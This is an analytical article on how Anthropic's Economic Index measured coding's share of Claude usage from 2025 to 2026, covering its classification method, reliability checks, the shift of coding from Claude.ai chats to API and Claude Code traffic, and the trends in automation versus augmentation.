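# Coding's share of Claude usage in Anthropic's Economic Index reports, 2025 to 2026

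## How Anthropic measures coding's share

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets on what people use Claude for. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, began the series in February 2025 and had published six reports by June 2026. For each report, the company's researchers sample Claude traffic, use Claude to label it, and calculate what percentage goes to each kind of work.

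*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first report, set out the method. Anthropic (2025) repeated the analysis in March, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In September, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) added the first-party API, the direct programmatic access that Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and developers. Anthropic's January 2026 report added Max plan subscribers to the chat sample. The March 2026 report again paired chats with API traffic, which included work done by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In June 2026, Anthropic replaced short samples with continuous ones, showed Claude Code's results separately, and grouped chats with sessions in Cowork, a product for long-running agentic tasks.

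| Report | Sample dates | Products covered |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 16–23 December 2024 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro) |
| March 2025 | 11 days after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February–March 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro) |
| September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 (Claude.ai); August 2025 (API) | Claude.ai (Free, Pro); first-party API |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro, Max); first-party API |
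| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro, Max); first-party API |
| June 2026 | Continuous, including April and May 2026 | Chat and Cowork; Claude Code; first-party API |

Appel and colleagues label the first sample "Jan 2025" in their charts, and Anthropic kept that date in 2026, but the million conversations behind Handa and colleagues' coding figure date from the week before Christmas 2024. Handa and colleagues also drew a sample in January, which they used to study occupational skills.

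A single week may also be unusual. In June 2026 Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A seven-day sample includes weekdays and weekends in their usual proportion, which an 11-day sample cannot do exactly. Neither corrects for seasonal changes, such as a drop in coursework in February 2026 that Anthropic attributed partly to winter holidays.

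### From a conversation to a percentage

Suppose a user pastes a Python script into Claude.ai and asks for a fix to the error that stops it. If the conversation is sampled, it goes through Clio, a system in which Claude labels and groups conversations so that analysts see only aggregates. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described the system in *Clio* (2024).

In the February 2025 method, Clio first screens conversations for relevance by having Claude 3.5 Haiku answer yes or no to the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The word "possibly" makes the screen broad. When Handa and colleagues sorted the conversations that had passed, 23% were not work, and coursework made up 5–10%. They kept these because most still matched some occupation's tasks. For example, someone planning their own meals is asking for a dietitian's work.

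Once the script passes, Clio tries to match it to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. O*NET has nearly 20,000 task statements, too many for the model to process at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged them in a tree. They converted each statement into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning and grouped similar statements into neighbourhoods averaging 40 statements. Claude then proposed broader tasks for each neighbourhood, removed duplicates and assigned every statement to one of the broader tasks.

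The finished tree has 12 tasks at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 O*NET statements at the bottom. The researchers aimed for an equal ratio between levels, which would put √(12 × 19,530) ≈ 484 tasks in the middle. Claude therefore chooses among 12 options first, then among about 40 on average at each of the next two steps. For the broken script, it would plausibly choose the technology branch, then the branch for programming and debugging computer systems, and finally a statement about correcting errors in software.

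At each step Claude must pick the single most relevant option, so a conversation that mixes debugging with drafting an email counts only once. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation and got qualitatively similar results.

Handa and colleagues then matched tasks to occupations. Each O*NET task belongs to one or more occupations, and each occupation belongs to a major group, such as Computer and Mathematical. Where occupations shared a task, its conversations were split equally among them. If four occupations shared a task with 100 conversations, each would receive 25. If one of the four were outside the computing group, its 25 conversations would not count toward coding's total, even if all 100 were about code.

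To protect privacy, Clio also leaves out any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts. This removes rare tasks but keeps common programming tasks.

### How reliable the labels are

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand. They judged the label acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the base. Because the sample was small, the 86% figure could be off by five or six points in either direction. The conversations came from users who had submitted feedback, because the researchers had permission to read those. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that such conversations probably differ from ordinary use.

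Errors at the base level affect coding's share less than one might expect from the 86% figure. If Claude confuses one debugging task with another, the conversation usually stays in the computing group, so the group's total does not change.

The researchers also checked their results with a method that didn't label conversations one by one. They used Clio to group about 2.8 million conversations from 28 November to 18 December 2024 by what users had asked for, then matched whole groups to O*NET. The results correlated with the original ones at 0.95 or better for broad occupational categories, but the correlation fell as low as 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. This is good reason to trust the broad categories over any ranking of individual tasks. It is weaker evidence for coding's exact share, because coding was more than three times the size of the next category, so two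 methods could disagree about it by several percentage points and still correlate very highly.

Programmers might also inflate the count by opening a new chat for every bug. To test this, Handa and colleagues counted accounts instead of conversations for each task, and the distribution across occupational categories barely changed.

### What counts as coding

Coding's share of Claude.ai use in the December 2024 sample depends on how coding is measured. Tasks from Computer and Mathematical occupations made up 37.2% of conversations. Anthropic has used this measure in its later reports, and in January 2026 it described these tasks as "(mostly) coding-related", though they also include IT support and data work.

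Clio's top-level technology category is broader, at nearly 50%. Claude created it by grouping similar task descriptions, so it can include technical work that the official classification puts under other occupations.

The next level down gives a narrower definition. Handa and colleagues put software development and website maintenance at about 14% of conversations, and programming and debugging computer systems at roughly 11%. Their total, 25%, is probably the closest of the three figures to what most people mean by programming. It excludes system administration and hardware or software troubleshooting, which account for 4–6% each.

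In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a classifier that labels a conversation by its main output instead of its task. On that measure, code and technical work accounted for about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations. If a user asks why a loop fails and Claude explains without writing new code, the conversation could count as a programmer's task under O*NET but as an "explanation" under the new classifier. The one-sixth share is not evidence of a fall from 37.2%, because the two figures define coding differently and cover different periods and products.

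### Why a falling share can hide growth

Coding's share is the number of coding conversations divided by the number of all conversations, so it can fall while coding grows. Take an invented case in which Claude.ai has 10 million conversations in one week, 4 million of them about coding. A year later it has 20 million in a week, 7 million of them about coding:

- first week: 4 ÷ 10 = 40%
- second week: 7 ÷ 20 = 35%

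Coding's share of Claude usage falls whenever coding grows more slowly than total usage. Coding has grown by 75% while total usage has doubled, so its share has fallen by five percentage points.

This case would look the same as a real decline in Anthropic's samples. Through March 2026, Anthropic drew about a million Claude.ai conversations for each report, regardless of total traffic. In the invented case, a researcher would find 400,000 coding conversations in the first sample and 350,000 in the second, and might conclude that people had started coding less. Total traffic figures would show whether they had, but the reports give percentages and sample sizes, not totals. Anthropic noted in March 2025 that its chart showed the share of usage "rather than absolute usage". A year later it described a rapidly growing user base and rising sign-ups, which make the invented case realistic, but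 it gave no figures for either.

### What changed between reports

Anthropic used the relevance screen in only one report. In March 2025 it switched to removing only conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged, and said that the two approaches led to similar results. Including conversations unrelated to any job should, if anything, lower coding's share. The share rose by about three points in that report, so dropping the screen probably didn't cause the increase.

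The classifying model changed more often. Anthropic moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025, then to Sonnet 4 for the September report and Sonnet 4.5 for January 2026. A new model can sort the same conversations differently. Appel and colleagues tested this on their August 2025 data, but for the share of conversations in which users handed work over to Claude, not for coding's share. The result was 49% with Sonnet 4 and 45% with Sonnet 3.7. The test does not show how much a change of model would affect coding's share, but four points is more than that share changed between any two consecutive reports up to March 2026.

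The January 2026 sample also added Max subscribers, who may well code more than people on the free plan. The original Claude.ai sample excluded use through Team and Enterprise accounts. The chat series also excludes work done in Claude Code, and the API figures count single prompt-and-response pairs instead of whole conversations.

Anthropic gives two figures for coding's share in its November 2025 sample, 34% in one chapter and 36% in another. A change of a point or two between reports is therefore too small to draw conclusions from.

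### Whose coding the Index measures

O*NET categories describe the task rather than the user's job, so a student or shop owner who asks Claude to fix a script is counted with professional programmers. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, roughly 30% of the about 9,700 respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage worked in Computer and Mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employees. A large part of the user base therefore seems to work in computing, though the survey left out infrequent users and is not representative of the general population. Users' jobs can also differ widely from the tasks they bring to Claude. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions.

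Anthropic also cannot see what happens to the code afterwards. Handa and colleagues point out that a user may copy a snippet into a working program, rewrite it or use it only for inspiration. The share measures requests for help, so a discarded script counts as much as one that a company runs for years.

The most serious limit is that all the data come from one company's products. Handa and colleagues found that usage varied even among Claude models: people used Claude 3.5 Sonnet relatively more for coding and the older Claude 3 Opus more for creative writing and educational work. Claude.ai also produced only text at the time, which would have put off people who wanted images or video.

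*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found, using OpenAI's data, that computer programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages on consumer plans. It counted messages by topic, whereas Anthropic counts conversations by occupational task, so comparing 4.2% with 37.2% exaggerates the difference. The narrower 25% from Clio's two programming branches is a fairer comparison, and it is still about six times as high. Claude's relevance screen cannot explain much of the gap, because coding's share stayed high after Anthropic removed the screen.

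More likely, the two products attract different people. Appel and colleagues attribute coding's lead partly to Claude's strength as a coding model and partly to how quickly developers adopt new tools and pass them on. If developers choose Claude because it is good at coding, its coding share will be well above that of AI chatbots in general.

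## Coding's share of Claude.ai conversations

Computer and Mathematical tasks were the largest category in every Claude.ai sample from December 2024 to February 2026. Their share in the first sample was 37.2%, a figure Anthropic announced in February 2025. Up to November 2025, no other category exceeded about 15%.

| Sample | Computer and Mathematical tasks, share of Claude.ai conversations | Variations |
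|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 37.2% | |
| February–March 2025 | 40% | 39.6% before rounding |
| August 2025 | 36% | 36.9% in a chart |
| November 2025 | 34% | 36% in another chapter |
| February 2026 | 35% | Newer occupation codes; probably about 30% on the old ones |

Appel and colleagues give two figures for coding's share in August 2025, 36% in their text and 36.9% in a chart. The chart also gives higher figures than the text for education (12.7% versus 12.4%) and science (7.4% versus 7.2%). In all three cases, the relative difference is 2–3%. Excluding conversations that matched no occupational group from the chart could produce this difference, but the paper does not explain it. According to the chart, coding's share in August 2025 was almost exactly the same as in December 2024.

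### The peak in early 2025

The peak comes from a sample Anthropic drew just after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model was the default on the website and mobile app, so it handled the vast majority of the conversations. In its March 2025 update, Anthropic called the rise in coding modest and said it had expected one because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on coding benchmarks. It put the increase at three percentage points, the largest of any category, though a rise from 37.2% to 39.6% is 2.4 points.

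Anthropic did not test its explanation. Existing users may have brought more code to a better model, or developers may have come to try it just after the launch, in which case some of the increase would soon fade. The model also had a new "extended thinking" mode, which let it reason for longer before answering. Users turned it on for around 8% of software developers' tasks. If that rate held for all computing tasks, the mode would account for about 3% of all conversations, roughly the size of the increase. The mode could have attracted the extra coding, but its users might equally have brought the same work without it.

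Education and science gained share in the same sample, which Anthropic had not predicted. The company suggested that AI might be spreading through the economy, people might be applying code to new fields, or the model might have improved in unexpected ways. If the second explanation is right, the computing category would understate how much code Claude writes, because a biologist's request for a data-analysis script may count as a scientific task.

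### Whether the latest share is 35% or 30%

Anthropic's March 2026 report contains two figures that seem to conflict. Computer and Mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, but their share had "decreased by 18%" since August 2025. The August share was 36.9%, so a fall to 35% is a decrease of only 5%. An 18% decrease would leave about 30%, and a decrease of 18 percentage points would leave 19%.

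The most likely cause is a change in how Anthropic assigned tasks to occupations. Anthropic notes in a footnote that the 35% figure uses the 2019 version of the O*NET occupation codes, whereas earlier reports used the 2010 version. A revision can merge, split or move occupations. Anthropic's method divides a shared task's conversations among all the occupations that perform it, so the computing group's total can change even when users ask for the same things.

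Anthropic does not state in the main text which codes it used for the 18%. There are two ways to make the numbers agree:

- If it used the 2010 codes for both dates, the February 2026 share was about 30% on the old codes and 35% on the new ones.
- If it used the 2019 codes for both dates, the August 2025 share was 35 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 43% on the new codes, compared with about 37% on the old ones.

The new codes add five or six points to the computing group, and coding's share fell by nearly a fifth in six months. The apparent recovery from 34% in November to 35% in February is therefore probably due to the new codes. Under the old codes, the share more likely fell to about 30%.

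The June 2026 report weakly supports this. About 30% of its survey respondents worked in computing, which Anthropic called "comparable to their share of Claude usage" without specifying which products that usage covered. If it included Claude Code, the share in chat alone would probably be lower than 30%. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Index page still listed its last update as June 26, so no later report had settled the question.

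### Why code is only a sixth of outputs

About a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations produced code or technical work, according to the output classifier that Anthropic introduced in June 2026. The classifier covers more than 30 types of output and detected an output in 93% of conversations. The most common types were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). About a third of conversations produced conversational outputs such as explanations, and another third produced written work such as documents and presentations.

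A sixth is about 17%, well below even the 30% estimate for computing tasks, but the two figures are compatible because computing tasks don't always produce code. Suppose that 30 of 100 conversations involve computing tasks and 17 of those produce code. The other 13 might produce a design document or advice on which database to use. Some code also comes from other occupations' tasks, such as a teacher's request for a quiz app, so the share of computing conversations that produce no code must be even larger than in this example.

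### What grew instead

If newcomers with broader interests were displacing coding, other categories should have grown at its expense. Up to August 2025 this did not happen, as the figures in Appel and colleagues' chart show:

| Category | December 2024 | February–March 2025 | August 2025 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 37.2% | 39.6% | 36.9% | −0.3 |
| Education and library | 9.3% | 11.0% | 12.7% | +3.4 |
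| Science | 6.3% | 6.8% | 7.4% | +1.1 |
| Office and administrative | 7.8% | 7.0% | 8.4% | +0.6 |
| Arts, design and media | 10.2% | 9.4% | 8.5% | −1.7 |
| Management | 4.5% | 3.1% | 2.7% | −1.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | 4.7% | 3.8% | 2.5% | −2.2 |
| Business and finance | 5.9% | 4.4% | 3.1% | −2.8 |

Education's share rose 3.4 percentage points, while coding's fell only 0.3. The largest losses were in business and finance, whose share almost halved, and in engineering, management and the arts. Appel and colleagues suggest that AI was spreading fastest in synthesising and explaining knowledge, possibly because this work benefits more from Claude's reasoning.

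Much of the growth in education came from requests to develop instructional materials, which rose from 0.2% to 1.5% of conversations. Appel and colleagues think this may reflect adoption by teachers. The overall increase in education is more striking because the August sample was taken during the summer holidays in much of the northern hemisphere.

New features also changed what people asked for. After Anthropic added web search in March 2025, tasks that involved searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% of conversations. After it launched a Research mode in April, internet-based research rose from 0.003% to 0.27%. New features can therefore make chats more varied even if the same people are using the product.

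Coding's share fell more clearly after August. In November 2025, Anthropic found that education had reached 15%, mostly through help with coursework and preparing teaching materials. November is term time in many countries, so part of that increase may be seasonal. The arts category also grew, as more people asked for copyediting and help with fiction, while science fell. By February 2026, management had risen back from 3% to 5%, though the new occupation codes may have affected that figure too.

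The March 2026 report also breaks conversations down by purpose. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. School holidays explain part of the fall in coursework, which was 12 points in countries where most students were on a break and five points in countries where term was under way. A student's programming assignment is coursework by purpose but falls under computing rather than education by occupation, so a drop in coursework can also lower coding's share.

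Work therefore accounts for the remaining 46% or so of conversations in both samples. If work and personal use had grown proportionally as coursework shrank, work would have risen to 50% and personal use to 38%. Instead, work's share stayed about the same and personal use rose to about 42%, so the drop in coursework doesn't fully explain the growth in personal use.

### Whether early adopters explain the lead

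Anthropic attributes these changes to an adoption curve, in which early adopters favour a few high-value uses such as coding and later adopters use Claude for a wider range of tasks. If this is right, coding's lead in chat should keep shrinking as Claude reaches more people.

Appel and colleagues note that an individual developer can usually start using Claude without a complex approval process, unlike someone who wants to use it in medicine. This early advantage should fade as other organisations approve AI tools, but a lead based on Claude's strength at coding could last.

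#### Differences between countries

Coding accounted for over half of Claude use in India in August 2025, compared with roughly a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues compared overall use across countries by dividing each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. India scored 0.27, meaning its share of use was about a quarter of its share of the working-age population. Singapore scored 4.57 and Israel 7.

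Across countries, coding's share was about 0.7 percentage points lower for each one-unit increase in this index. The relationship was very weak, with differences in per-person use accounting for less than 1% of the variation in coding's share. If there were no real relationship, a slope at least this steep would still occur by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.385). Appel and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is noisy. Of the four occupational groups they charted, only office and administrative support had a slope clearly different from zero.

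Some of the noise comes from weighting every country equally. Malta's 283 conversations counted as much as the roughly 208,000 from the United States. In a sample as small as Malta's, a coding share of 35% has a margin of error of five to six percentage points.

The slope is also too shallow to explain India's high coding share. It predicts a difference of about three percentage points between India and Singapore, but India's share was at least 13 points above the global figure. Appel and colleagues point to India's large information technology sector, which is a better explanation than low adoption. Users in India asked for help with the layout and styling of web and mobile apps at 2.4 times the global rate.

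Anthropic's January 2026 report provides better evidence that use changes as countries become richer and adopt AI more widely. Personal use was most common in rich countries, which fits the adoption curve. But coursework was most common in the countries with the lowest income per person, so early use there was not only technical.

Even a strong pattern across countries would not show how any one country changes over time. India's coding share may stay unusually high when far more of its people use Claude, because of its software industry. Within the United States, per-person use is higher in states with more computing workers, and the size of that workforce accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states. Heavy use can therefore mean that a place has many programmers, rather than that adoption has spread beyond them.

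A better test would follow each country's coding share as its use grows. Anthropic has published country data since September 2025, but changes in the classifying model complicate the comparison. Coverdale (2026), who developed the *aieconindex* software for analysing the Index's data, warns that the version of Clio also changes between releases.

#### Differences between new and experienced users

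Data on individual users are closer to what the adoption curve describes. In February 2026, Anthropic found that personal requests made up 44% of conversations among the newest users and 38% among people who had joined a year earlier. Requests from long-standing users included AI research and operations in Git, a tool for managing versions of code, while the newest users' requests included haikus, sports scores and party food.

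The sampling week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users, so the sample may make new users look more casual than they normally are. The comparison also leaves out everyone who had stopped using Claude. If casual users from a year earlier were more likely to leave, those who remained would look more serious and technical than the original group.

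The ten most common tasks accounted for 22.2% of use among people who had joined within the past six months and 20.7% among those who had joined earlier. This goes against the adoption curve, since newcomers' use should be less concentrated if they bring a wider range of tasks. The difference is small, but it suggests that experienced users also find new uses for Claude over time.

#### A sudden drop in concentration

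The ten most common tasks across all Claude.ai users made up 21% of conversations in the first sample, 23% in August 2025 and 24% in November. Their share fell to 19% in February 2026. In November the most common task, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6% of conversations.

Use became slightly more concentrated for most of a year, while coding's overall share was falling from its peak, and then became much less concentrated in three months. A gradual widening of the user base does not fit this pattern well. Anthropic attributes the drop in concentration partly to changes in coursework and personal use, and partly to coding moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code was growing.

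This movement could lower coding's share in chat even without new users. Suppose that 37 of 100 conversations are about coding. If 10 of those move to another product, 27 of the remaining 90, or 30%, are about coding. The share would also fall to about 30% if all 37 stayed and new users added 23 conversations on other subjects.

Coding's share of Claude.ai conversations may have fallen because people use Claude for as much coding as before but do some of it outside Claude.ai, or because coding has become a smaller part of what people use Claude for. Coding's share of API traffic rose during the same months, which fits the first explanation, while the influx of casual users fits the second. Both probably contributed, so the fall on Claude.ai overstates how far Claude use as a whole has moved away from coding.

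## Coding in business API traffic and Claude Code

API customers connect their own software to Claude and pay by the amount of text processed instead of a flat subscription. Coding makes up a larger share of their traffic than of Claude.ai chats, and that share rose in the months when coding's share of chats fell.

For the first API sample, Appel and colleagues randomly selected one million prompt-response pairs from August 2025. The pairs came from a pool of customers who accounted for about half of first-party API usage. The sample excludes companies that reach Claude through other firms' cloud platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock.

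| Occupational group, August 2025 | Claude.ai | First-party API |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 36% | 44% |
| Office and administrative | 8% | 10% |
| Science | 7% | 7% |
| Arts, design and media | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| Sales | 2% | 4% |
| Education and library | 12.3% | 3.6% |

Much of the gap in coding's share between chats and the API arises because education tasks are rare in the API. Students who want help with an essay have little reason to write a program that calls Claude. Excluding education, coding would make up 41% of chats and 46% of API records, narrowing the gap from eight points to under five.

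Appel and colleagues also grouped the API records by what customers had asked for, without using O\*NET. The 15 largest groups covered about 54% of traffic. Two were not technical: marketing and other professional writing (4.7%), and processing business and recruitment data (1.9%). The other 13, which ranged from debugging web pages to building AI systems, made up about 47% of traffic. Smaller groups must include some coding, so 44% is, if anything, a little low.

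### Growth to about half of API traffic

By November 2025, coding's API share had edged up to 46%, according to the first chapter of Anthropic's January 2026 report. The second chapter gives 52% for the same sample, probably because the two chapters divide by different totals. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for that sample defines an occupational group's share as its percentage of *classified* tasks, which excludes records that Claude could not match to a task or that Anthropic withheld for privacy. Excluding those records would raise every group's share by the same proportion, and the office category does rise similarly, from 13% to 15%. If this explanation is right, about one API record in nine had no usable label. The 46% figure is comparable with August's 44%, and Anthropic compares the two.

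In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the computing share of API tasks had increased by 14% since August 2025. If this is a relative change, like the 18% decrease in chat, the share rose from 44% to about 50% in February 2026 (44 × 1.14 ≈ 50). The share could be somewhat higher under the newer occupation codes, which seem to have enlarged the computing group in chat.

This is the latest figure available for the series. The main text of Anthropic's June 2026 report gives no occupational breakdown of API traffic.

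Another Anthropic study found a similar share. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the tool calls that AI agents made through the public API. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or searching a file. The study covered only agents, while the Index samples all API traffic, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence.

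### How coding moved out of chat

Anthropic attributes the opposite trends in chat and the API to coding work moving from Claude.ai to the API. A developer who used to paste a function into Claude.ai and copy the corrected version back can now have Claude Code open the file, edit it and run the tests. Claude Code sends requests to Claude through the API, and by February 2026 it had "grown to represent a large share of sampled traffic".

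The timing is consistent with programming work moving from chat to the API. Coding's API share rose by about two percentage points between August and November and by about four between November and February, when the ten most common tasks' share of chat also fell suddenly. Because programming is well paid, such a move would also help explain why the average US wage for the tasks people brought to Claude.ai slipped from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, while the average for API tasks has risen since Anthropic began tracking it.

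But the percentages would look much the same without any migration if companies that had never used Claude.ai brought new coding work to the API while casual users joined the chat product. Some migration is very likely, because an agent is much more convenient for working on files. It is harder to say how much of the change migration explains, because work on the API is counted differently.

### One job, forty records

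Suppose a developer wants to add a password-reset page to a website. In Claude.ai, she asks for the code, then pastes in an error message and asks for a correction. The Index counts this once because it is all one conversation.

In Claude Code she might type four prompts, and Claude might take ten actions after each one. These numbers are typical in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. If every action takes one call to the model, the password-reset page produces 4 × 10 = 40 API records. The true number varies widely because Claude can take several actions in one call, and one prompt sometimes leads to over 100 actions.

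Anthropic cannot put the 40 records back together because nothing links an API request to earlier ones. Claude therefore has to label each exchange as if it stood alone.

A few agent jobs can therefore move coding's API share a long way. Take 1,000 API records, 440 of them about coding, and add three password-reset jobs:

- before: 440 ÷ 1,000 = 44%
- after: (440 + 120) ÷ (1,000 + 120) = 50%

Three coding jobs are enough to reproduce the whole increase in coding's API share since August 2025. Removing the same three jobs from 1,000 Claude.ai conversations, 370 of them about coding, would lower the chat share from 37.0% to 36.8%. The size of the API increase is therefore a poor guide to how much coding left chat.

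Other API uses also take several calls. A customer-service bot that answers someone ten times, for example, produces ten records. Coding's share of records overstates its share of jobs only if coding jobs take more calls on average than other jobs, which seems likely while agents are mostly used by programmers. If coding jobs averaged ten calls and other jobs averaged two, 1,000 records split evenly between them would represent 50 coding jobs and 250 other jobs, so coding would account for half of the records but only a sixth of the jobs.

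Counting calls has some justification, though, because a job that takes 40 calls usually involves more work than a question Claude answers in one. Treating them as equal would also distort the measure. The API share is closer to measuring how much Claude does, while the chat share is closer to measuring how often people ask it for something. Neither can replace the other, and their average would have no clear meaning.

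Splitting jobs into separate calls also spreads coding over more categories. One call may count as diagnosing an error, the next as rewriting a program and the next as testing it. Anthropic says this is why the ten most common API tasks' combined share rose only from 32% to 33% between November and February, despite the influx of coding. Some of an agent's calls may not count as coding, since about 13% of the sessions in Anthropic's Claude Code study produced data analysis or prose.

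#### Whether Claude Code was in the 2025 samples

Anthropic states in a footnote that the February 2026 data include Claude Code. It does not mention the product in its descriptions of the August and November 2025 API samples. The remark that Claude Code had "grown" suggests that it was already present on a smaller scale, but Anthropic gives no percentage for it in any of the three samples.

If the samples included Claude Code from the start, the rise to about 50% reflects a real change in API traffic, magnified by the number of calls. If Anthropic added Claude Code in 2026, some of the rise comes from the wider sample. Inclusion from the start seems more likely, because Anthropic compares the three samples without warning of a break, though it gives such a warning for the occupation codes. The customers may also have changed, since the August pool covered about half of API usage and Anthropic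 does not say how much the later ones covered. Anthropic began reporting Claude Code separately in June 2026, which should remove the uncertainty about its inclusion from future comparisons.

### Why coding leads

The API data can partly test the three reasons Appel and colleagues gave for coding's lead: Claude is strong at coding, developers are open to new tools, and they need few approvals.

People used Claude for a largely similar mix of tasks in chat and through the API, even though the users differ. Coding came first in both, and science, management, and business and finance each had the same rounded share in both. Appel and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude's abilities matter more than the product in determining what people use it for.

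Claude is used heavily for coding, but coding may not be what it does most reliably. In November 2025, Anthropic had Claude judge whether each chat had succeeded. Claude rated 61% of conversations in a large group of software requests as successful, compared with 67% of all chats and 78% of those about managing everyday life. Unless Claude grades its own coding work unusually harshly, people use it for programming despite a below-average success rate. Software requests are harder, and a program that needs some repair can still save hours.

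Data from outside Anthropic supports the idea that developers are open to new tools. Appel and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey in which 9.7% of firms reported using AI in early August 2025. In the information sector, which includes software publishers, the share was one in four, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. The API probably favors developers further, since someone has to write code before a company can use it.

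Easy approval is the least convincing of the three explanations for coding's lead in API traffic, because a company that builds Claude into its systems has usually made a formal decision to do so. If easy approval were the main reason for coding's lead, the lead should be smaller in the API than in chat, but it is larger.

### Code repositories as ready-made context

Appel and colleagues suggest a further reason, which is that the information Claude needs is easier to gather for coding than for some other work. To reorganise part of a large program, Claude may have to read all of its code, which usually sits in one repository. To plan how to sell to an important client, it would need the company's customer records and what account managers know but have never written down.

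Anthropic tested part of this idea by comparing the length of inputs and outputs across tasks. API customers pay for both, so they have reason to supply only as much background as a task requires. Tasks with 1% longer inputs had outputs about 0.38% longer on average, so doubling the input corresponds to only about 30% more output. Outputs for computing tasks were 20% longer than average. If those tasks followed the same pattern, their inputs would be about 60% longer than average.

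Long and complex outputs thus seem to need a lot of background, which favours fields where that background is already digital. But outputs for educational tasks were longer still, at 25% above average, and education made up only 3.6% of API traffic. The argument holds only if companies find it easier to supply background for code than for other complex work. That is plausible, but Appel and colleagues did not measure it. They also point out that some models perform worse on very long inputs, which could produce the same pattern.

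### What price shows

Coding leads API use even though it is expensive. An average API record for a computing task cost over 50% more than one for a sales task, yet computing accounted for 44% of records and sales for 4%. Across occupational groups, a 1% higher cost went with about 3% more use, probably because the work worth giving to Claude also tends to involve more text, which raises its cost.

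To separate the two, Appel and colleagues compared tasks within the same occupational group and adjusted for how people worked with Claude on those tasks in chat. After these adjustments, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use. At that rate, a task that costs 50% more would get about 11% less use, far less than the elevenfold difference between computing and sales.

The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and after the adjustments, cost explained only 2.5% of the remaining variation in use. They also treat how customers would respond to a cheaper model from a competitor as a separate question. The figures give the cost of each record, so a coding job split into 40 calls looks far cheaper than it is. Correcting for that would make customers' willingness to pay for coding more striking.

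### Which advantages are likely to last

Businesses found more uses for Claude beyond coding in late 2025 and early 2026, but the API data show no sign yet of those uses displacing code. Anthropic found that office tasks rose from 10% of API traffic in August to 13% in November, as companies automated work such as sorting email and processing invoices. It also reported that by February, automated sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share in three months. Coding's share kept rising too, possibly because agents make many calls. Developers' head start should still shrink as AI spreads to other professions.

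Coding's advantage of having its context in one place will probably fade more slowly. Companies can digitise their records and connect them to Claude, but that takes money and reorganisation. Some of what experienced staff know may never reach a database. Cheaper models would barely change the mix if customers are as insensitive to cost as the August data suggest.

Claude's strength at coding keeps programmers in the lead, but how long that lasts depends on how quickly Claude improves at other work and how quickly agents spread outside software. The Decoder describes other industries as barely getting started with agents. Once accountants and lawyers hand whole jobs to agents, each job will also generate dozens of API records, and coding's share could fall even if programmers use Claude more.

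## From working with Claude to delegating to it

Anthropic also measures how much of their programming people delegate to Claude, which coding's share of usage doesn't show. It has Claude label each sampled conversation with one of five patterns of use. Handa and colleagues defined these patterns and grouped them into automation, in which Claude does the task with little human input, and augmentation, in which the person and Claude work together.

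| Pattern | Group | What the user does | Coding example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a whole task with minimal back-and-forth | Asks for a script that renames photos by date |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Mainly reports what happens when they try Claude's output | Runs the script, pastes in the error message, and repeats until it works |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines Claude's output over several turns | Asks for a login page, then for a simpler layout |
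| Learning | Augmentation | Seeks an explanation | Asks why a loop never ends |
| Validation | Augmentation | Has Claude check their own work | Pastes in a database query and asks whether its logic is right |

If a conversation shows several patterns, Claude picks the most frequent one, or answers "None" if it is unsure. Handa and colleagues checked 150 labels by hand and judged 90.7% of them to be the best choice, with a margin of error of about five points. Some mistakes, such as confusing a directive conversation with a feedback loop, don't affect the totals because both patterns count as automation.

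Classifying feedback loops as automation matters a great deal for coding, since Handa and colleagues found that the vast majority of these loops were about coding and debugging. A programmer who spends an hour pasting error messages into a chat is involved in the work, but her conversation counts as automation because she is only relaying results. In an April 2025 study of software development, Anthropic acknowledged that this pattern differs from traditional automation because a person still has to supervise it.

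### The balance in chat

Automation's share of Claude.ai conversations peaked in August 2025 and then fell to slightly above its starting level. The February 2026 figures below come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's March 2026 report.

| Sample | Automation | Augmentation | Directive use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 41% (originally 43%) | 56% (originally 57%) | 27% |
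| February–March 2025 | about 43%, on the original basis | 57%, on the original basis | |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | about 32% |

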